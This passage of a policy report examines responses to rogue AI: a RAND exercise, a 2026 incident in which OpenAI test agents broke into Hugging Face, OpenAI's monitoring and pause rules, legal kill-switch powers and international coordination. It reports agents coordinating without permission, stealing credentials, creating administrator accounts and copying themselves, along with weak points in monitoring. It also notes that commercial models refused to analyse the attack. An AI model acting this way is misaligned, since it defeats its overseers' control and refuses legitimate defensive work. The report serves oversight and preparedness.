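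Once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a private channel to the Chinese government, set up before any crisis, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the chaos. Some players in every group wanted plans for developing AI-based cyber defences quickly.

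Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy machines the AI could use. Others warned that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Many players thought the country's current capabilities would not be enough. They said the agents were already so widespread that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

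#### What four runs can establish

An exercise like this is good at revealing questions that nobody has prepared for. The players, some of whom had held senior government posts, could not say which systems the government should shut down first or how. If a detailed plan had existed, at least some of them would probably have known about it.

Four runs are much weaker evidence of how common a view is. Even if only 60% of such groups would raise an issue, there is a 13% chance that four groups chosen at random would all raise it. RAND didn't choose its players at random, and it slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs.

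The design also influenced the main finding. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first part and asked the players to consider it, so attribution was bound to come up. The players preferred incompatible responses, and this result is more informative because the scenario didn't require it.

The exercise could not test whether any countermeasure would work. RAND had written both parts in advance, so the agents spread regardless of what the players decided, and nobody played the AI. RAND may run the scenario again with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether faster attribution leads to better decisions, but not whether anyone can identify an attacker that quickly.

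### The Hugging Face incident as a test of response

The attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 provides evidence about how quickly people respond to a real incident. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages when they should have been working separately, and that the roughly 700 attackers were among them.

#### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through monitoring software that uses AI to sort important security alerts from routine ones. The attackers were detected from several alerts combined, not from any single one. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, a date that METR's examination of the agents' records supports. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days.

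But Hugging Face may not have faced the attack at full strength for long. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and the attack had weakened considerably before Hugging Face ended it. METR doesn't know why they stopped. So we can't tell from this incident how well the company would have coped if all the agents had kept going.

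A drill might have revealed some of the problems in advance. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack, so the company also advises others to choose and check, before they need it, a model they can run themselves.

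#### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI owned the agents and the servers they ran on, so it could have stopped them at any time. It had several chances to do so before the attack.

| Date (2026) | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
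| 5 July | Staff take a compromised internal system offline after an outage |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Staff connect the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the main model's family |
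| 29 July | Staff find another version from the same family and shut it down |

The long delay happened mostly because people did not recognise what they were seeing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

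After attacking Hugging Face, the agents turned to OpenAI's own research computers, and their activity there, not the earlier attack, triggered the alert on 19 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether the intruders had reached its data.

In the first hours of 20 July, soon after understanding the problem, staff shut down the channels the agents were using to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Later that day, they blocked the test from running anywhere in the company.

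Finding every version of the models involved took longer. OpenAI had full authority over its own machines, but it needed nine days after identifying its agents to find the last known one. A government trying to stop copies at many companies would probably need much longer, unless each company kept an up-to-date list of every model it was running.

The incident also lets us compare RAND's exercise with a real case of attribution. RAND's players wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unknown AI, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the attack by comparing ordinary security records. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. This confirmation came nine days after the first break-in. By then, Hugging Face had removed the intruders without knowing whose they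 were, much as RAND's players hoped to do with their no-regret actions.

#### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. Under the pause rule it adopted after the attack, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after detection, long enough for one or two rounds of copying at the speed Air and colleagues measured. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

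OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in. That is plausible, because the company had not been running these monitors on the test and the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing.

The incident is still a weak test of the monitors, because OpenAI used what it knew about the incident to improve the ones in its investigation, and the monitors it now uses may include those improvements. METR did not check the claim, because its own investigation did not cover OpenAI's response.

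An alert also has to lead someone to act. Staff received the 27 June alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default, but frequent false alarms could weaken it. METR reports that OpenAI's tests in July launched tens of thousands of agents. If 50,000 agents ran in a day and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert about one in a thousand, staff would receive 50 false alarms and could spend up to 25 hours checking them. Under that pressure, they might start dismissing alerts too easily.

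OpenAI could test the rule by secretly planting new kinds of misbehaviour among ordinary tests, then checking whether the monitor raised an alert and whether the staff on duty paused the activity in time.

#### What the incident leaves untested

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive or escape from people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things". The agents also depended on OpenAI's servers. The incident is therefore good evidence about how people detect and stop agents running on servers that the agents' owner controls, but weak evidence about how people would hunt for copies spread around the world.

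Nobody sent an AI after the agents in the incident, and Hugging Face's AI tools helped to detect them. Albergotti (2026) therefore goes too far in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* when he argues that the incident tested the hope that humanity could use its own AI against a rogue one, and that the idea "came up short". He has a better case about understanding an attack afterwards. METR's investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, using about $400,000 in computing credits, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

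Evidence from several incidents would be better than evidence from one. METR wants AI companies to record such events systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. Researchers could then compare response times across companies and see whether those times were improving. The records would still omit any incident that an AI had successfully concealed.

### Judging a threat with almost no data

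The EMP Commission faced a similar shortage of evidence when Congress asked it to assess a nuclear electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack on the United States, which had never happened. *Assessing the Risk of Catastrophic Cyber Attack* (Frankel, Scouras and De Simone, 2015), written for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how the Commission worked and what others could learn from it. Frankel was the Commission's executive director and Scouras was on its staff, so they are not neutral, but they are frank about its failures.

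Congress wanted to know how likely an attack was within 15 years. The Commission declined to say, because the answer depended on political decisions nobody could predict. Instead, it set an upper limit on the threat by asking what weapons an enemy could build and how much damage they could do.

It then gathered evidence in three ways:

1. It commissioned tests of modern equipment, including cars, mobile phone towers and power-line switches, because earlier results were too few and too old.
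2. It asked power engineers, telecommunications specialists and the Federal Reserve what the failure of particular components would mean for the systems they knew.
3. It had two teams model the economic damage from a similar attack.

Planners could use the same approach for a rogue AI. They can test whether a model is able to break into computers and copy itself, even if they disagree about how likely it is to go rogue. They can then ask cloud companies and grid operators what would happen if they had to shut down particular machines. AI test results would go out of date even faster than those for electronics, so planners would have to repeat the tests for each new generation of models.

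The two economic models produced answers that differed almost tenfold, and nobody found out why. If the Commission had used only one, its answer would have looked far more reliable than it was. An error that large could reverse a decision about a countermeasure. In the earlier invented example, disconnecting several countries' networks cost $200 billion. If the true cost were $2,000 billion, disconnecting them would not be worthwhile even if the threat were certain.

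#### Where expert judgement misleads

The commissioners did not fully agree on their conclusions and settled on saying that a pulse could cause catastrophic damage, without properly defining "catastrophic". Frankel and colleagues point out that "could" fits both a low and a high probability. Other people later claimed, wrongly, that the Commission had called the worst outcome the most likely one or had predicted the deaths of two-thirds of Americans. A government can reasonably buy protection against a pulse because it could cause such damage, but before relying on one to stop a rogue AI, it needs to know whether the pulse would work.

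Experts can also exaggerate a danger by assuming the worst at every step. If an estimate combines five independent pessimistic assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 100,000. Failures in real systems are often connected, so the true chance may be much higher, but the result can still be a scenario that leaders have little reason to plan for.

Frankel and colleagues are equally critical of simple calculations that treat failures as independent or reduce a decision to expected costs and benefits, because they think these methods don't suit large systems whose parts affect each other. This is a fair objection to using such calculations to decide whether to shut down a country's networks, but they are still useful for finding which assumption matters most, and therefore what to test first.

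Experience of minor attacks can be misleading too. Frankel and colleagues argue that most cyberattacks are nuisances, which are poor evidence of what a sophisticated opponent could do. Similarly, a company that had stopped a hundred clumsy AI agents might become too confident that it could stop a capable one that was trying to hide.

Finally, an assessment can leave out how people will react. Frankel and colleagues suggest that a cyberattack too weak to threaten a country's existence might still provoke a response that escalates to nuclear war. RAND's players risked a similar escalation when they considered military action in case China was behind the attack. If a government blamed the wrong suspect for a rogue AI's first attack, its response might therefore do more harm than the attack itself.

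## Who could order them, and what must be arranged in advance?

A cloud company's staff may have practised a shutdown until they can finish it in ten minutes, but they can't start until somebody with authority gives the order. A rogue AI can keep copying itself while they wait. Suppose each copy tries to make another once an hour and succeeds one time in ten. If responders remove no copies and suitable machines don't run out, one copy becomes, on average, about ten in a day and 100 in two days. Two days is a short time to find the right law, collect evidence and persuade a judge.

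Officials need legal powers mainly when companies don't act on their own. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons this might happen: the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the AI has turned the company's passwords and monitoring against it, or people can't agree in time that they have lost control. They warn that a hostile AI would try to bring about all four at once.

### Cutting the power within the law

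Colgan and colleagues at Brown University concluded that US officials couldn't lawfully cut an AI's power fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the problem as primarily legal. Grid rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site urgently, and they date from a time when nothing happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. A utility normally cuts off a customer because of unpaid bills, dangerous equipment or a shortage of electricity, and none of these reasons may apply to a data centre hosting a rogue AI.

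Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is poorly suited to cutting off a rogue AI's electricity because its purpose is to keep electricity flowing. It lets the Department of Energy order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in a war or emergency, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) reports that the department's own rules define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of supply. A federal appeals court has now confirmed that this is a narrow power for immediate threats to the grid, and an AI attacking hospitals from a well-supplied data centre would not pose such a threat.

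A 2015 US law lets the Secretary of Energy order emergency measures to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a cyberattack. Officials might use it to disconnect a data centre that an AI was using to attack power companies. But the law requires a malicious act, and it is unclear whether an AI with no human behind it can commit one.

That leaves the courts, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. In April 2011, the Department of Justice used such an order against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal money. The order let officials replace the criminals' servers and send the infected machines a command to stop the malware.

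The investigators in the Coreflood case could prepare before they went to court. Investigators dealing with a rogue AI would have to establish, while it was spreading, which company to name, what that company controlled and why their evidence was reliable.

### Closing networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the US president emergency powers over communications. In a war, a disaster or another national emergency, the president can close or take over radio stations, which probably include mobile phone masts. The power over cables, which carry most internet traffic, applies only after the president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States. It is doubtful that a rogue AI with no state behind it can wage war, even if its attack killed as many people as a war would. A president might make the proclamation anyway, and judges would probably hesitate to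 overrule it during an emergency.

Even then, the power covers only facilities within American jurisdiction, so a president could not use it to make a foreign backbone company withdraw its routes. The government would also have to compensate the owners of any network it took over. No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet, so the order would be unfamiliar to companies, and some might challenge it. In 2010, senators proposed more specific powers for cyber emergencies, but opponents called the proposal an internet kill switch, and it never became law.

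The United States has a prepared procedure for switching off mobile phone service in a limited area, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. Security officials make the request. A coordination centre in the Department of Homeland Security questions them about whether the shutdown is necessary, then confirms to the phone companies that the request is genuine. It also coordinates the restart. A similar procedure for data centres would settle in advance who may request a shutdown, who checks the request and whom to call.

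### A shutdown through export controls

In June 2026, the US government showed that it can act fast against a model that its developer hosts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The department ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so the order in effect shut both models down worldwide, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

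The department used export control law, which is meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal, his larger complaint is that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or what standard of evidence to apply.

The precedent is of limited use against a rogue AI. Export controls restrict who may use a model, but an AI acting by itself can operate without users. Anthropic could comply because it controlled the servers, and the same letter would not have affected a stolen copy on somebody else's machines.

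### The proposals of 2026

Several legislators and governments considered a dedicated shutdown power in 2026. None of the proposals below had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a shutdown | Systems covered | Copies the developer doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A loss-of-control scenario | Very expensive models with large revenues | Not covered in practice |
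| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Advanced models sold in the United States | Not covered in practice |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the developer can't or won't act | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Advanced models from large developers | Only with help from cloud companies |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, under general emergency laws | Serious danger to the public | No specific AI systems | Possible on British territory, but untested |

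#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. It would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The order would be triggered by a loss-of-control scenario, which The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

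According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

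These conditions leave large gaps. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. The revenue condition could also exclude a model in its first year on sale. In Colgan and colleagues' example of a rogue agent on rented servers, the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to qualify. The developer would qualify but have no control over the agent. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three borders in Palisade's experiment, probably cost far less than $100 million to train.

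Slow reporting could also delay a shutdown, because companies would have 15 days to tell DHS about an incident. Moran has introduced a separate bill that would cut the deadline to seven days and send reports to the Commerce Department, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His chances may improve then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party considers action on AI necessary.

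#### The AI Emergency Button Act

A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, saying the requirement was too open-ended and asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

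The objection stopped the shortcut but not the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. But the Emergency Button Act would do little if a developer that controls the switch decided not to use it because it didn't believe the warning or didn't want to lose the income.

#### California

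California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on AI in September and convened a panel of experts. The resulting report, published on 16 November, recommends that state officials be able to halt a dangerous model immediately. The developer would have to obey the shutdown order first and could challenge it in court afterwards, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

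This proposal would require more preparation than the federal bills. Developers would have to plan with cloud companies how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days now, and 24 hours if catastrophe was imminent. In the example at the start of this section, the rogue AI would have about ten copies after 24 hours and about 100 after 48.

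The recommendations have no legal force until the state legislature acts on them, and California currently has no such shutdown power. The state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has said he will work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could complicate this by stopping states from imposing new requirements for audits and incident reports. California's officials would depend on those audits and reports for evidence. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would spare stricter state laws, but had not published the text by late November.

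#### The United Kingdom

The British government has refused to create a dedicated power to shut down AI, but it does have general emergency laws. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious harm to the public, for example by disrupting energy or communications. These can allow officials to confiscate or destroy property. Under the Communications Act 2003, ministers can also order the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a network company's services to protect public safety or national security.

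Whether these laws apply depends on the danger to the public, not on who developed the AI or how much it earned. They might cover a stolen copy in a British data centre that the American bills would miss. However, ministers would have to draft the regulations during the crisis, and no court has considered whether they could use the laws this way.

### Would a switch make things worse?

The main objection to a compulsory switch is that an attacker might misuse it, as Nvidia argued about chips. Officials might also order a shutdown by mistake. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that companies' work "could be disrupted overnight" if a model they depended on suddenly became unavailable. The Washington Examiner made a stronger claim in the title of a 2026 piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

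How much a switch would help an attacker depends on its design. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DW explains, the company would disable or slow down the technical processes itself. DHS would not get a device for turning models off. A company that hosts a model can already disable it or slow it down, so the law would create far fewer new weaknesses than a remote switch inside every chip, provided that staff had to carry out each order.

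An attacker might still forge an order. A rogue AI could impersonate an official and tell a company to shut down the models defenders were using against it. The procedure for mobile phones guards against this by having one known centre confirm each request. A company could also call back on a number stored beforehand, or require orders from two officials who used separate communication systems.

Outages are harder to avoid because an effective shutdown interrupts whatever depends on the model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells security software, advises companies to list the models that each of their essential processes depends on. Barlet suggests having alternatives from other developers. Alternatives are sensible preparation for ordinary failures too, but they would help much less if officials had to suspend several developers' models at once.

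Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks governments are more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop a cyberattack. He also told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that companies might do only the legal minimum, creating a "false baseline of safety".

The history of section 202(c) supports his worry about misuse. National Law Review reports that the Department of Energy issued 21 emergency orders between 1977 and 2024, mostly in response to heat, cold and storms, and then 61 in two years. It used some of them to keep ageing power stations open. The courts rejected the Michigan order about a year and a half after the department first issued it, which is longer than a developer could wait to get a mistaken shutdown lifted.

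California's requirements for the least restrictive measure and for prompt court review would reduce this danger. An automatic expiry date would also help, since officials would have to justify each extension. But none of these safeguards should delay the initial order, because a delay would help the AI more than the developer.

Frazier and Klaassen, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), raise the more basic problem that it remains unclear who would use a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Colgan and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism, that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Both criticisms are fair. The AI Kill Switch Act names a decision-maker, but an order to a developer won't stop an AI running in a building the developer doesn't know about.

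### Acting across borders

An American order may be enough to stop an AI in Virginia, but it would not be enough to stop one in Shenzhen or São Paulo. If the United States sent a hunter/killer AI into foreign networks, the break-in would look like American sabotage to the networks' owners. Disabling foreign internet routes would look equally hostile, and an electromagnetic pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation.

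International law lets a state take otherwise unlawful countermeasures against another state that has wronged it, but the country where copies of the AI are running may have done nothing wrong. A government that entered foreign computers without permission would therefore probably have to plead necessity. That defence requires a grave and imminent danger, no other way to avert it, and no serious harm to other countries' essential interests. Carefully deleting a few files might qualify, but a worldwide internet shutdown almost certainly would not.

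#### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, along with a broader dialogue on advanced AI. The players in RAND's exercise had wanted such a channel. Either government could use it to send a warning or a denial within minutes.

A channel by itself doesn't commit either government to shut anything down, and the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, even though the two countries already had a defence hotline.

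In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that could lead to war. A similar agreement on AI would give each government a reason to report an escape it would rather keep secret. It would be harder to enforce, because an escaped AI can be much easier to conceal than a nuclear explosion.

#### What governments could agree on beforehand

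Members of the United Nations have already endorsed voluntary norms for behaviour online. They are supposed to help when another state's essential services come under attack, and not to knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyberattacks. Governments could turn these general promises into specific arrangements for a rogue AI:

- officials who answer at any hour and can prove that their messages are genuine
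- a standard set of evidence, such as the AI's known network addresses and digital fingerprints of its files
- a time limit for each country to search and isolate its own data centres after a credible request
- advance notice of any measure that could look like an attack
- a promise not to exploit the crisis for military advantage

A digital fingerprint is a short number that a program calculates from a file. It would let a Chinese cloud company check its disks for an American model without receiving the weights, which neither government would want to share. The check would miss copies that the AI had altered, since even a small change produces a different fingerprint.

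The time limit is probably the most valuable item because it lets governments cooperate, each using its own laws on its own territory, instead of sending software or missiles across borders. The United States and China could achieve a lot by themselves, since they host most of the largest AI data centres. Governments would still need some way to deal with a country that refused, and advance agreement would at least make it easier for them to act together.

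### Preparing before an incident

In a 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment. They want companies and governments to agree on warning signs, decide in advance who must hear about them, and give staff safe ways to report problems. They also want containment measures ready before they are needed.

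Stix and colleagues' playbook for Apollo Research puts more weight on limiting what an AI can do. They recommend controlling where people deploy it, what tools and connections it has, and what it has permission to do. For example, a model that drafts letters in a hospital office needs no access to the hospital's drug pumps. Companies can set such limits now, without first solving how to make an AI's aims safe. The playbook adds emergency plans, testing before deployment and continuous monitoring for the period when an AI could cause a catastrophe.

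Governments and companies have acted on parts of this advice, though much of the progress followed the attack on Hugging Face.

| Recommendation | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agree on definitions and warning signs | Little, since official definitions still set different thresholds |
| Decide how to escalate an alert | OpenAI has a 30-minute rule, and California requires incident reports within 15 days |
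| Prepare and test containment | Some developers have improved their systems, while California's testing requirement is only a proposal |
| Protect staff who report problems | California has protections and may extend them to contractors and former employees |
| Limit an AI's tools and permissions | Mostly left to companies |
| Coordinate between countries | The United States and China have announced a channel |

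Few companies that use AI have made even basic preparations. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent. Kiteworks had expected 60%. The company benefits from such findings because it sells security products, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's slow response to the attack on Hugging Face.

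Independent testers could check whether companies' plans work, but they have a conflict of interest if the companies choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told California legislators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The California panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors instead.

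Limits on tools and permissions also have to work when an AI tries to get around them, as OpenAI's agents did. Even good controls may eventually fail if people have to maintain them for decades. A 1% chance of a serious failure each year means a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years. The limits therefore reduce the need for emergency powers but don't remove it.

The people best placed to act early also need protection from the cost of being wrong. Suppose a data centre operator gets a warning that a customer's servers are running a rogue AI, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is true. If the warning is false, disconnecting the customer will cost the operator $2 million in compensation. If it is true and the operator does nothing, the AI will cause $1 billion of damage, of which the operator will bear only $5 million. Disconnecting costs the operator $1.8 million on average and waiting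 costs it $500,000, so it waits, even though waiting costs society as a whole $100 million on average.

National Law Review explains that Section 202(c) protects companies that follow an emergency order even if a court later overturns it. A law on AI emergencies could give the same protection to data centre operators that act on a confirmed request, instead of leaving it to each customer's contract. It could also require the government to compensate customers if the warning turned out to be false.
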